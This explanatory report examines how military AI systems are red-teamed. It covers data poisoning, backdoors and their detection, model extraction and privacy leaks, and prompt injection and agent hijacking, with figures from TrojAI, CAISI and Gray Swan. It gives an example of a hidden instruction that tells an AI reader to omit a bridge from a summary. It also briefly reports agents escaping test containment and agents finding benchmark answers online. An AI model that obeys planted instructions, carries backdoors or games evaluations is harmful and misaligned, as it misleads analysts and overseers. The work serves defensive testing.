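Cruder poisoning lowers the model's overall performance. If the tester gives random labels to 2,000 of the trucks, the poisoned records contradict the clean ones, the network can't fit both, and accuracy falls. ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, repeats a finding that poisoning 3 per cent of a training set lowered accuracy by 11 per cent, but it doesn't name the model or the task. According to the National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a study for the US Air Force, ordinary tests on held-out data can catch an attack that pushes performance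 below the required level. This works only if the held-out data is clean, so it needs as much protection as the training data.

Researchers on the BadNets project created the first backdoors in image classifiers and showed that a simple visual trigger could make a network misread a stop sign. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports that these backdoors could survive when someone retrained the network for a new task. A military developer who adapts a free public model could therefore inherit a backdoor from it.

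A person checking the yellow-square photographs would notice trucks labelled as sheds. *Clean-label* poisoning avoids this because every label is correct. Ali Shafahi and colleagues introduced it for images in a 2018 paper, *Poison Frogs!* They altered correctly labelled training images so slightly that they looked normal, but inside the network they resembled one particular image that the attacker wanted misread. Training on them caused the network to misclassify that image, without the attacker having to add a trigger to it.

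Correctly labeled data can also contain a trigger. In one experiment that Reese and colleagues describe, the testers took network traffic from harmless programs such as Gmail and Skype, inserted a trigger into some of it, and kept the label "benign". Checking the labels would not reveal the trigger, since they are all correct. A model trained on this data can learn to treat the trigger as a sign of harmless traffic, and an attacker can then put the same trigger into traffic from a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

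An enemy may be able to poison training data without using a computer. The National Academies list camouflage and deception among the ways to do it. For example, an army could paint the same mark on all its trucks for a year while foreign satellites photograph them, then remove the marks on the first day of a war. The foreign analysts would have labelled every truck correctly, but their detector might have learned to rely on the mark.

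### The 250-document study

Researchers used to measure poison mostly as a share of the training data. This made large language models look fairly safe, because even 0.1 per cent of their training text is more than most attackers could plant. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested whether the share was the right measure in their paper *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

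The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the learned numbers, mostly weights) from scratch. In the main comparison, each model was trained on about 20 tokens, or word fragments, per parameter, so the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. Each document contained an ordinary passage, then the trigger, then random gibberish. They also used more or less clean text in some runs and trained each setup three times, for a total of 72 models.

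The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The models then wrote gibberish after the trigger but normal text without it. The team measured this with perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack, and by the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. The effect was much the same across model sizes, although the 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's, a share about 22 times smaller.

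The team also taught a partly trained 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the training data. In another experiment, the team poisoned fine-tuning, a later stage of training, so that a trigger made a model answer harmful requests it would otherwise have refused. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

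ExecutiveGov's summary that 250 documents are enough for a language model "of any size" goes beyond these results. The largest model in the study had 13 billion parameters, and gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach. Souly and colleagues don't know whether subtler behaviour would need more documents. They also didn't test whether the backdoors survive all the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and they found that further training on clean text slowly weakened the German-switching backdoor. The study doesn't give a number for image detectors, which are SABER's main focus.

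Even so, the result makes data audits hard to rely on. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. If the clean ones were about as long, the largest training set held roughly 155 million documents. An auditor who read a random one per cent would have to find two or three poisoned documents among 1.5 million.

### Looking for a backdoor in a finished model

A buyer often gets a model without its training data and has to inspect the model itself. The National Academies point out that testers cannot try every possible trigger for a backdoor. A 10-by-10 square of black or white pixels has 2^100 possible patterns, or about 10^30. Testers look for signs of a backdoor instead.

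*Trigger reconstruction* (or trigger inversion) works backwards from the wrong answer. It uses much the same search as an evasion attack, but for each possible answer t it looks for one small pattern that works on almost everything:

```
find the smallest pattern p for which
f( x with p added ) = t, for nearly every test image x
```

Making a clean model label every truck, car and tree a "shed" should take a large pattern, but in the poisoned model a small yellow square is enough. If nine of the ten possible labels each require a pattern covering a fifth of the image and the tenth requires only a fiftieth, the tester has reason to suspect that the tenth is the attacker's target.

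The tester also has a picture of the possible trigger, although people can't always recognise it. In a competition that Reese and colleagues describe, 100 people tried to identify reconstructed triggers from eight options. For one team's reconstructions, 92 per cent recognised a clownfish, but only 17 per cent recognised a strawberry, which is hardly better than guessing.

The main limitation of this method is that clean models can also fail when someone adds a small computed pattern, which is how adversarial patches work. Some models also learn shortcuts from data nobody has tampered with, such as associating cows with grass. Reese and colleagues call these "natural trojans". A reconstructed pattern therefore shows that the model has a weakness, but it may not show that anybody put it there. This may not matter much to a tester who only wants to know whether the model is fit to field, but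 it matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to accuse the supplier.

*Weight analysis* looks for backdoors in a model's weights without running the model. The tester takes a collection of models already known to be clean or backdoored, calculates summaries of their weights (such as averages, extremes and spread), and trains a much simpler model to tell the two groups apart. The method is fast, and in six of seven rounds of tests, one team's tool checked all the models in under an hour. But it needs a collection of known models, which a military buyer with a single custom-built detector may not have. It also tends to work less well on larger models, because a backdoor can spread over more weights and change each of them less.

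*Behavioural probes* test how the model responds to particular inputs. One method, STRIP, blends a suspicious image with several others and checks whether the model's answer changes. The answer should vary if the image is ordinary, but will stay the same if it contains a trigger strong enough to override everything else. This can catch an attack in progress, but before fielding it helps only if one of the test images happens to contain the trigger.

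Reese and colleagues' testers trained simple probes on 40 language models with known backdoors to tell from a model's internal values whether its backdoor was active. The median score was 0.993, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The average fell to 0.865 for models trained so that the planted response could appear anywhere after the trigger, instead of right after it. The testers needed to know the triggers to train the probes, so these scores show that a known backdoor can be detected from a model's internal values, but not that a tester could find an unknown one.

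### What TrojAI found

The fullest evidence on these methods comes from TrojAI, a programme run from 2020 by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the US intelligence agencies' counterpart to DARPA. Reese and colleagues wrote its final report. The programme's testers built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. Competing teams submitted detectors, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology ran them on models the teams had never seen.

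The main score was the area under the ROC curve. It is the chance that a detector finds a randomly chosen backdoored model more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. These are the scores of the two main methods on five tasks where Reese and colleagues report both, sometimes from different teams:

| Task of the inspected models | Weight analysis | Trigger reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection | 0.75 | 0.93 |
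| Steering a simulated agent | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| The same, with randomised layouts | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Spotting malicious Android apps | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Spotting botnet traffic | 0.72 | 0.71 |

Trigger reconstruction did much better on object detection, the task closest to the drone example, but it needed a specialised tool. Its developers tested it on 594 object detectors and reported an average detection accuracy of 0.94, against 0.61 for tools adapted from simpler image classifiers.

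The scores probably overstate what a buyer could achieve, partly because about half the test models had backdoors, which should be rare in real models. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a detector catches 90 per cent of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of clean ones. In TrojAI's mixture, about nine in ten flagged models would have a backdoor. If only 10 models in 1,000 had one, the detector would flag 9 of them along with 99 clean models, so only about one in twelve flagged models would have a backdoor. False alarms were a major problem throughout the programme even with the favourable mixture.

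The teams could also adapt their detectors to each round, because they usually had sample models to practise on, which an enemy would not provide. When the testers ran the early image-classification detectors on models from other rounds, many did badly. Changes in how the developer had trained a model, such as the number of passes through the data, could also make a detector less reliable.

For language models, the top four teams all scored a perfect 1.00, but in a round with only 12 test models. If six of them had backdoors, finding all six would not rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, that a method misses almost four in ten backdoored models. One team's tool, BAIT, has more evidence behind it, averaging 0.98 across 125 models. But BAIT searches for a fixed sentence that the backdoor makes the model produce, so it seems poorly suited to a backdoor like the one in the 250-document study,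 which makes the model produce different gibberish each time.

Weaker backdoors can also be harder to detect. The testers collected 12 language models whose triggers worked less than 95 per cent of the time and tested them with the four detectors that had previously scored perfectly. The worst of the four did little better than guessing. In an earlier round, on models that answer questions about a text, weaker backdoors had lowered the typical score by less than 0.05. An unreliable trigger may still be enough for an attacker if it will appear in the model's input many times.

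Backdoors can be hard to remove even after testers find them. TrojAI scored each repair by multiplying the share of the trigger's success it removed by the share of ordinary performance it kept. One method for image classifiers scored above 0.9, but the best language-model repair on the published leaderboard scored 0.52 and left the triggers working about 66 per cent of the time. Reese and colleagues call complete removal unsolved.

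Since a search before fielding can miss a backdoor, the National Academies propose that testers also plant one, trigger it, and check whether the system that monitors the model in use detects the failure. This test suits backdoors that lower the model's overall performance. The monitoring system might not detect a backdoor that only makes the model miss a single truck.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

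*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that even better detectors can't find some backdoors, provided that certain standard assumptions in cryptography hold.

Their example is a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm delivers a model h' and keeps a secret key. With the key, it can turn any application x into a slightly different one, x', that gets the opposite answer:

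```
x' is close to x,  and  h'(x') = the opposite of h'(x)
```

The backdoor counts as undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell h' from an honestly trained model. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. A backdoor still counts as undetectable if finding it would take longer than the age of the universe.

The first result concerns a tester with black-box access. The firm can take any model and add a hidden check for a digital signature, the cryptographic method used to show that a software update is genuine. The altered model behaves exactly like the original unless the input contains a valid signature. Nobody can feasibly forge a signature without the key, so the tester can't find even one input on which the two models differ. The proof assumes only that secure signatures exist. It doesn't cover a tester with access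 to the weights, who might notice the added check.

The second result does cover that tester, and even one who also has the training data. The firm uses the agreed data and training method, and tampers only with the random numbers that the method starts from. A tester could tell these numbers from untampered ones only by solving mathematical problems that cryptographers believe to be intractable. But the proof applies only to two simple types of model, those built on random Fourier features and random networks with a single hidden layer, whereas modern object detectors have many layers. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the proof extends to other popular training methods.

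Testers mainly need to consider who the attacker is. In both constructions, the attacker trains the model or at least controls the version the customer receives. An intruder who can only add photographs to a data store has less control, and Goldwasser and colleagues think poisoned data would probably leave traces that existing statistical methods could find. TrojAI's better scores fit this view. The signature backdoor would also be hard to use through a camera, because the attacker would have to arrange objects in front of the lens to produce exact digital values in the image.

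Detectors can still be useful despite the theorem, but a clean scan can't certify a model from an untrusted supplier. Tests for evasion attacks have the same limit, because a supplier could deliver a model that looks robust to every efficient test but has an adversarial example next to every input.

Goldwasser and colleagues also consider ways to disarm a backdoor without finding it. The customer could supply the random numbers for training and demand a mathematical proof that the firm ran the training correctly. This takes a lot of computation, and it is much harder when the customer is paying for the firm's expertise as well as its computers. The customer could train the model a little more, but the signature backdoor can be built to survive that. The customer could also add random noise to every input to drown out the attacker's small change. That works if the customer knows how large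 the change might be, but a firm that knows the noise level can prepare a larger change.

### Copying a model through its answers

Model extraction copies the system under test without changing it. The red team submits inputs, records the answers, and trains a substitute model on these pairs. The copy is valuable in itself, and an attacker can also use it to design evasion attacks.

The usual measure of success is agreement:

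```
agreement = share of test inputs on which
            the copy and the original give the same answer
```

A copy's agreement with the original is different from its accuracy. If each is right on 90 of 100 images, they may make the same ten mistakes and agree on all 100, or make mistakes on entirely different images and agree on only 80. A copy that agrees on all 100 is more useful for planning an attack, because it reproduces the original's errors as well as its correct answers.

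The agreement figure needs a baseline too. If 80 per cent of the test images show empty ground, a "copy" that always answers "nothing there" will agree with a perfect original 80 per cent of the time. A test report should therefore give the agreement that a trivial copy would reach, along with the number of queries and what each query returned, because the red team can learn more from a full list of probabilities than from a single label. For an object detector, the testers must also decide how much two boxes around a vehicle have to overlap to count as the same answer.

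The National Academies recommend restricting queries as a defence against extraction. An enemy on the ground can rarely query a drone's detector, so extraction seems a greater danger for models that many people can query over a network, or for captured equipment that still runs but protects its weights.

### Testing for leaks of training data

*Inversion attacks* try to reconstruct training inputs or their features from a model's responses. The National Academies warn that these attacks can work even with limited access to the model. Training photographs reconstructed from a military model might show what a country's sensors can detect or which vehicles it has studied.

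A simpler test is *membership inference*, where the red team tries to work out whether a particular record was in the training set. Models are often more confident about examples they trained on. The testers might mix 1,000 training photographs with 1,000 others and let the red team guess which are which from the model's confidence. If half the guesses are right, the red team has found no leak. Both groups must come from the same source, or the red team may score well just by recognising a different landscape. The average can also hide a serious leak, because a method that identifies ten secret photographs with certainty and guesses about the rest would score only slightly above 50 per cent.

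The best-known safeguard is *differential privacy*. The developer adds carefully measured noise during training, so that including or leaving out any one record can change the probability of any result only by a limited factor:

```
P( result, with the record )  ≤  e^ε × P( result, without it )
```

A smaller ε gives more privacy but usually makes the model less accurate. With ε at 1, a red team that wrongly flags 1 per cent of outside records as training data could correctly identify at most about 2.7 per cent of the real training records. The guarantee covers single records, so it doesn't hide a fact that thousands of records share, such as that half the photographs show a new type of tank.

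In September 2026 Concurrent Technologies Corp., a Pennsylvania company, announced that it was building an AI Security Assessment Tool with the US Military Academy's Robotics Research Center at West Point. The tool is meant to test both copying and leakage. According to the company's account, reported by the trade outlet ExecutiveBiz, it uses a "model-stealing pipeline" assembled from code the company wrote for earlier projects. It is meant to identify which model designs and training methods leak the most, and which parts of a model an attacker would probably target. The researchers also plan to measure how well differential privacy and adversarial training protect against theft, and how well privacy techniques hide the traits of the training data.

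That last comparison could be the most useful, since differential privacy doesn't guarantee that traits of the whole dataset stay hidden. But the announcement only describes what the Army's academy wants to measure. It gives no results, query limits or agreement scores, so it isn't yet evidence of how easily anyone can copy a military model.

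## Tools for testing language models and AI agents

An evasion toolbox needs an image, a limit on how far each pixel may change, and a correct answer to compare with the model's. A language model that summarises intelligence reports or drafts plans is harder to test. Its input is open-ended text, so testers can't set a simple limit on the attack. Two good summaries of the same report may have few sentences in common, so someone has to judge the answers. The model also generates text partly at random, so an input that produces a harmless answer on one run may produce a harmful one on another.

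Many of these models now work as *agents*, which can operate other software to search files, send messages or run programs. A successful attack can therefore make an agent take an action as well as give a bad answer. DARPA excluded generative models from SABER. Most of the public evidence on testing them comes from government AI institutes, universities and companies, which used civilian tasks.

### Instructions hidden in the material

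*Prompt injection* means putting instructions into a model's input to redirect it. An attacker can type the instructions in directly or hide them in an email, web page or file that the model will read during a task. The second method, indirect injection, is the greater threat to a military assistant. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025 by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses the term *agent hijacking* for indirect injection that makes an agent take harmful actions. Agents are vulnerable because developers generally combine their own trusted instructions and outside data into a single input without clearly separating the two.

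Suppose an assistant reads 300 captured documents and foreign news reports each morning and lists signs of troop movements. An enemy could add an instruction to one document for any AI that reads it to leave out any mention of a certain bridge. The enemy would need no access to the network or the model's weights and, unlike the attackers in the 250-document study, wouldn't have to get anything into the training data. Much of what an intelligence assistant reads comes from people with a reason to tamper with it. A planning assistant that can send email could do more damage, since the hidden instruction might be to forward the plan.

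A prompt injection can arrive through a camera as well as in a file. The printed sign that made a simulated drone land on a crowded roof was one example.

An analyst may never find out that an AI agent has been hijacked. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, a March 2026 paper on a public attack competition, points out that users tend to see only an agent's final response, which may show no sign of a successful attack. Contestants therefore had to make the agent carry out a harmful action and keep any clue out of its final response. A military test could usefully score these two things separately, because a hijack that the analyst notices does much less damage than one that nobody notices.

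### How an automated test runs

A red team can write such attacks by hand, but it needs software to cover dozens of objectives and repeat each attempt many times. An automated test usually runs as a loop:

1. The testers set an objective they can check, for example that the morning summary leaves out the bridge although three of the documents mention it.
2. They generate attempts, either from a library of templates or with a second language model that writes new ones.
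3. They run each attempt on the system under test, ideally with the settings, filters and connected software that its users will have.
4. They grade the result.
5. They repeat. The attacking model revises attempts that failed, and the software also reruns unchanged attempts to allow for chance.
6. They report the numbers of attempts and successes, the settings, and the full record of each run.

The revising works much like a query attack on an image model, but it changes wording instead of pixels. Grading is harder. If the objective is an action, such as sending an email, a fixed rule can check the logs for it. A rule can't judge whether a plan is slightly worse than it should be, and nobody can read thousands of plans, so testers often use another language model to grade them. That model's mistakes then affect the attack success rate.

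### Two automated systems compared

In April 2026 Lempinen and colleagues, at the University of Oulu in Finland, released AVISE, a free framework for building such loops. As a demonstration, they ran 25 scripted conversations on each of nine openly available language models, with between 3 billion and 120 billion parameters. In each conversation, they tried over several turns to get the model to give instructions for something harmful or illegal. They ran each script first with a small second model rewording the messages to fit the target's replies, then with fixed wording. The same small model graded each final answer as a pass or a fail.

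By the grader's count, the adapted scripts succeeded against all nine models, at rates from 8 to 84 per cent. The researchers then checked every conversation themselves. These are the numbers of successful attacks by each count, for all the models together and for one of them, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano:

| Models | Scripts | Grader's count | Researchers' count |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | Fixed | 60 of 225 | 19 of 225 |
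| All nine | Adapted | 113 of 225 | 108 of 225 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | Fixed | 13 of 25 | 2 of 25 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | Adapted | 10 of 25 | 6 of 25 |

The grader agreed with the researchers on 92 per cent of the adapted conversations but only 79 per cent of the fixed ones. The fixed scripts often led a conversation off course, and the grader, which the researchers had set up for the adapted version, counted many of the resulting answers as successes. For Nemotron 3 Nano, these mistakes reverse the finding. Adapting the scripts made the attack slightly less successful by the grader's count but three times as successful by the researchers' count.

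The order of the two most resistant models also differs between the grader's counts and the researchers'. The grader recorded two successful attacks against Qwen 3.5 and three against Nemotron 3 Super, while the researchers counted three against Qwen and two against Nemotron. There were too few conversations for either ranking to mean much. The 95 per cent confidence interval for two successes in 25 runs from 2 to 25 per cent, and AVISE's reports recommend at least 100 runs.

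*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes a system, released in May, that automates more of the work. The tester states an objective in ordinary English, and an AI agent then chooses the attacks, writes and runs the test program, and reports its findings, each graded by severity. The agent can use more than 45 attack methods, including four for older kinds of model such as image classifiers, but the published trial covered only a language model. All three authors work for Dreadnode, and customers need the company's platform to use the system, so the authors have a commercial interest in the results.

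In a test on Meta's Llama Scout, the agent was given 68 objectives concerning harmful or biased content. It completed 674 attacks, comprising 7,727 trials, in about three hours without anyone writing code. The headline attack success rate was 85 per cent.

That figure seems inconsistent with the other results. The system classed 401 of the attacks as full successes, 20 as partial successes and 253 as refusals, so the success rate is only 62 per cent even when partial successes are included. The 85 per cent matches the 573 "findings" divided by the 674 attacks. There are 152 more findings than full and partial successes, and the system rated exactly 152 findings "low" in severity. The headline figure therefore seems to count 152 attacks that the model refused.

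Dreadnode used one outside model both to write the attacks and to judge them. A person can overrule the model's grades, but Dheekonda and colleagues do not report the grader's accuracy. Lempinen and colleagues do report it for theirs. A buyer also cannot compare Dreadnode's success rates with AVISE's, because AVISE's rate is per conversation, while each Dreadnode attack had about 11 chances to succeed on average.

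The paper's subtitle, *From Weeks to Hours*, also compares a measured time, three hours, with one that wasn't measured, because no team did the same job by hand. Dheekonda and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't formally compared the agent's choice of attacks with an expert's. They expect a comprehensive assessment to take days. If people check a sample of the grades, even that would be useful to the Pentagon, which wants to adopt new models within 30 days of their release.

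### Official tests of agent hijacking

CAISI tested agents for hijacking with AgentDojo, an open framework from the Swiss university ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging program Slack and a bank. In each scenario, the agent gets a legitimate task and, while working on it, reads data containing malicious instructions to do something else. The agent counts as hijacked if it completes the attacker's task.

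The agents ran on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models that had best resisted AgentDojo's standard attacks. The strongest of those attacks worked 11 per cent of the time. CAISI and red-teamers from the UK AI Security Institute then designed attacks for this model, developing them on some of the workspace tasks and testing them on others they had held back. The strongest new attack worked 81 per cent of the time. The new attacks also succeeded in the other three environments, so an enemy might not need to know the details of an agent's working environment.

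The model is now two years old, and neither figure applies to current models. The gap between the two figures still shows that adaptive attacks matter as much here as they do for image models.

CAISI also reported separate results for five of the attacker's tasks, which had an average success rate of 57 per cent. One task was to send a harmless email to a stranger. Another, downloading and running a malicious program, had a high success rate and could open the way to an ordinary cyber attack. Stealing large files and sending a ransom demand had a low success rate but would do great harm. The average doesn't show these differences, so a military report should list each task with its success rate and consequences.

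CAISI also compared Chinese and American models in 2025, and NIST reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. The evaluation compared DeepSeek's models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). The ratio is hard to interpret without the underlying rates, since 12 times 0.5 per cent is 6 per cent, while 12 times 8 per cent is 96 per cent. It would also be worth having someone else repeat the test, because an American government body was assessing a Chinese rival to American companies.

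Competitions bring in more attackers than an institute could employ. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* summarises a competition, hosted by the company Gray Swan, that required attacks to stay hidden. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models working as coding agents, computer-use agents and agents with other tools. They hijacked every model at least once, but each model faced about 19,000 attempts on average, so a single success is weak evidence of how vulnerable a model is. The models' failure rates differed sharply, and the more capable models were not always safer.

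In later tests, attacks developed against the more resistant models were particularly likely to work on the less resistant ones, but not the other way round. Image classifiers showed a similar pattern, with attacks computed on an ordinary copy hardly affecting a hardened one. A red team with only hidden-box access to a military assistant should therefore develop its attacks on the most resistant substitute it can find. It may also be able to borrow some, because the organisers share the full set of attacks with CAISI and the UK institute, according to *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*

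### Why one attempt is not enough

Suppose an attack works with probability p each time, and the attempts are independent. The chance that it works at least once in n attempts is:

```
1 − (1 − p)^n
```

An attack that works 5 per cent of the time has a 64 per cent chance (1 − 0.95^20) of working at least once in 20 attempts. A tester who tried it once would probably record a failure, but an enemy who planted the same hidden line in 20 documents would more likely than not succeed at least once. The tester needs 59 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the attack work at least once.

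CAISI repeated each of its five hijacking tasks 25 times, and the average success rate rose from 57 to 80 per cent. The formula would have predicted almost 100 per cent if every task had started at 57 per cent. The actual rate was lower because some hijacks work easily and others hardly ever do. If one attack always works and another never does, their average success rate stays at 50 per cent however many times testers try them. Testers should therefore apply the formula to each attack separately and then average the results.

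*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier month-long contest to make agents running on 22 frontier models break their operators' rules. Gray Swan (2025), which ran it with the UK institute, counted 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts, or about 3.4 per cent. At that rate, 20 independent attempts would have about a 50 per cent chance of at least one success. But real attempts are not independent, because contestants learn from their failures and share tricks. The 3.4 per cent is also an average across strong and weak models, and across skilled attackers and beginners. The rate may be far higher for a determined expert facing a weak model.

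Repeating a test helps only if the runs can differ. Testers sometimes turn down a model's *temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly it picks words, to make their results reproducible. They may then get nearly the same answer 20 times and learn little more than they would from one run. They need to test at the temperature the system will use when it is fielded.

### The harness the Pentagon wants

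US defence and intelligence agencies want a single system that can run tests like these on any supplier's model. In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon's Silicon Valley office for buying commercial technology, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies to propose an evaluation harness. This is software that connects to a model, gives it tests, scores the output and reports the results. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing* (2026) describes the project, named MYSTIC DEPOT.

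The harness must work on unclassified networks, in classified clouds and on air-gapped networks, which have no outside connection. It must simulate failing communications, support automated red-teaming, and compare people working alone, AI working alone and the two together. That comparison matters for security as well as efficiency, because the damage from a hijacked assistant depends partly on whether its user notices. ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek AI Evaluation Harness, Benchmark Proposals* adds that the benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks the harness runs, must keep suppliers from raising their scores by preparing for the test. Open models will provide the baseline scores.

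Peck, in Military Times, interprets the red-teaming requirement as testing whether an enemy's AI can hijack or confuse friendly models. The solicitation itself asks for "the execution of adversarial prompts and attack patterns". Either a fixed list of hostile prompts or attacks redesigned for every new model would satisfy that wording. CAISI's figures of 11 and 81 per cent show how much the results could differ.

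Testing is harder on an air-gapped network because the attacking and grading models have to run inside it too, and the red team can't recruit 400 outsiders to help. AVISE looks easier to move there than Dreadnode's setup, since its developers ran everything on one computer with two graphics cards, while Dreadnode's trial used models hosted by an outside service.

Companies had until 24 March to respond, and DIU doesn't appear to have announced an award since. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues in *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation* that the lack of proper evaluation is the core problem in the Pentagon's rapid adoption of AI, and that nobody should entrust military decisions to algorithms without stress-testing them first.

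### Keeping the agent inside the test

In a hijacking test, testers try to make an agent do something harmful, so they have to make sure it causes no real harm. In several incidents in 2026, models under evaluation reached real systems outside the test. Containment is therefore part of the test's design, along with the objectives and grading.

In CAISI's hijacking tests, the agents used simulated tools, so any phishing email they sent reached no one. To test whether an agent would download and run an unknown program, CAISI gave it a command line inside a container, a software compartment that stood in for the user's computer.

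An agent with internet access can also look up the answer to a test and get credit for a skill it may not have. CAISI reviewed transcripts of agents attempting 40 cyber security tasks and found that OpenAI's GPT-5 had solved a task by finding the solution online in three cases, and OpenAI's o3 in one. In another benchmark, agents had to fix old bugs in public software, and newer versions of that software already contained the fixes.

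Testers may need to contain the attacking agent as well. Dreadnode's red-teaming agent writes and runs programs, so a badly worded objective could send it after the wrong target. Testers can limit both agents to a list of approved addresses, give them passwords that work nowhere else, and keep a person ready to stop the run. They should also log every blocked attempt to reach any other address, because a planning assistant that tries to reach outside the test may do the same once fielded.

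Sealing off an agent makes the test less realistic. A simulated inbox holds fewer messages than a real one, and they may be easier to tell apart. The red team could start with simulated tools and then connect real ones one at a time, each with as few permissions as the task allows. An air-gapped network keeps an agent off the internet, but it may hold real classified files that a hijacked agent could delete or alter. The testers would therefore need a copy of the network that contains invented files instead.

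## Joining physical, AI, cyber and electronic attacks into one test

In most published tests of a model, the researchers already have the weights and control the input, so they skip the attacker's hardest work. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) compared the assumptions behind the six most studied kinds of attack with survey answers from 271 people who work with AI in industry. It found that all six could apply in practice, but that researchers often assume the attacker has information seldom available outside the laboratory.

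A combined test requires the red team to gain access to the AI system as well as affect the AI. In SABER, DARPA expects the red team to do both in the same exercise, for example by hacking a sensor to corrupt its images or by placing a patch where the camera will see it. DARPA doesn't intend to hand over passwords, install backdoors on sensors or give out model weights beforehand, though it presumably has to relax this for the white-box runs it also plans. The test continues after the model gives a wrong answer, to find out whether the mission suffers. Nathaniel Bastian, SABER's programme manager, complains in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that testing has been "overly focused on the model".

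### When a fooled model changes nothing

*A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) counts a system-level attack as successful only if the model's mistake leads to a failure of the whole system. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested whether attacks that fool a detector also cause the car to fail. They printed full-size stop signs carrying published attack patterns, filmed them from 45 metres down to 4, and recorded how often four detectors found the sign at each distance. They fed those detection rates into a simulated car with tracking, planning and braking software, and drove it towards the sign ten times at each of three speeds. The most effective attack had a success rate of 71.2 per cent against its detector, but none of the attacks made the car run the stop sign.

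The car's tracking software retains a detected object from one frame to the next, so the detector only has to find the sign before the car needs to brake, about 15 metres away at 30 mph. One of the patterns cut a detector's success from 80.1 to 38.2 per cent at 20 to 25 metres, but only from 100 to 90.4 per cent at 15 to 20 metres, so the car still detected the sign in time. Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to account for the car's tracking and braking, and violations rose by around 70 per cent (presumably percentage points, since the original attacks caused none). A team that tested the whole car against only the original attacks would have missed this weakness.

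The 71.2 per cent is also a poor measure of the attack's effect on the detector. It is the average miss rate over nine distance bands, and in the five furthest bands the detector never found an ordinary stop sign either. By the same calculation, the detector missed the ordinary sign 66.4 per cent of the time, so the attack added less than five percentage points. Part of the gap between the model's score and the car's behaviour therefore exists because the score includes misses that would have happened without the attack.

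Testing only the model can also make a red team overlook easier attacks. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), which describes Microsoft's experience, reports that crude methods can trick many vision models. It also cites a study in which attackers cropped, masked or stretched images instead of computing changes from a model's gradients. The red team should therefore test covering an object with a tarpaulin as well as applying a computed pattern.

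### The arithmetic of an attack chain

Suppose a red team wants to steal a drone detector's weights from a maintenance computer, use them to compute a roof pattern, and drive a truck past the drone without the drone reporting it. The chance that the whole chain works is the product of the chances at each step (all the figures are invented):

```
access to the weights                                     0.5
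pattern survives the camera, given access                 0.6
model misled, given that the pattern survives             0.8
mission affected, given that the model is misled          0.7

whole chain = 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.168
```

A model-only test would give a success rate of 0.8, because the testers supply the weights and insert the pattern directly into the image, but the full chain works about one time in six.

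Each figure after the first is a conditional probability, the chance that a step works given that all the earlier ones did. Measuring the steps separately can give the wrong figure. Suppose half the flights are under cloud and half in sun. The pattern survives the camera on 90 per cent of the cloudy flights and 30 per cent of the sunny ones, an average of 60 per cent. When it survives, it misleads the model 90 per cent of the time under cloud and 50 per cent in sun. The plain average is 70 per cent, but three-quarters of the surviving patterns are on cloudy flights, so the correct figure is 80 per cent. Testers therefore need to record all the steps on the same runs.

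Full runs are an inefficient way to test the later steps, because many attempts fail before reaching them. Out of 100 attempts, about 50 would gain access, 30 would get the pattern through the camera, 24 would mislead the model and 17 would affect the mission. Only the 30 that get through the camera would test the model. Testers could run the whole chain in some tests and give the red team access in the others, provided that they report the two sets of results separately.

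The last two figures depend heavily on the system around the model. If a thermal camera has to agree with the ordinary one, the chance of misleading the system might fall from 0.8 to 0.4. A human supervisor who catches half of the remaining errors would lower the final figure from 0.7 to 0.35. With both safeguards, the whole chain would work only 4.2 per cent of the time. DARPA has told bidders that the red team must consider effects on several sensors. It will also judge the team partly by how much an attack worsens the decisions of a human "on the loop" (someone who supervises the system).

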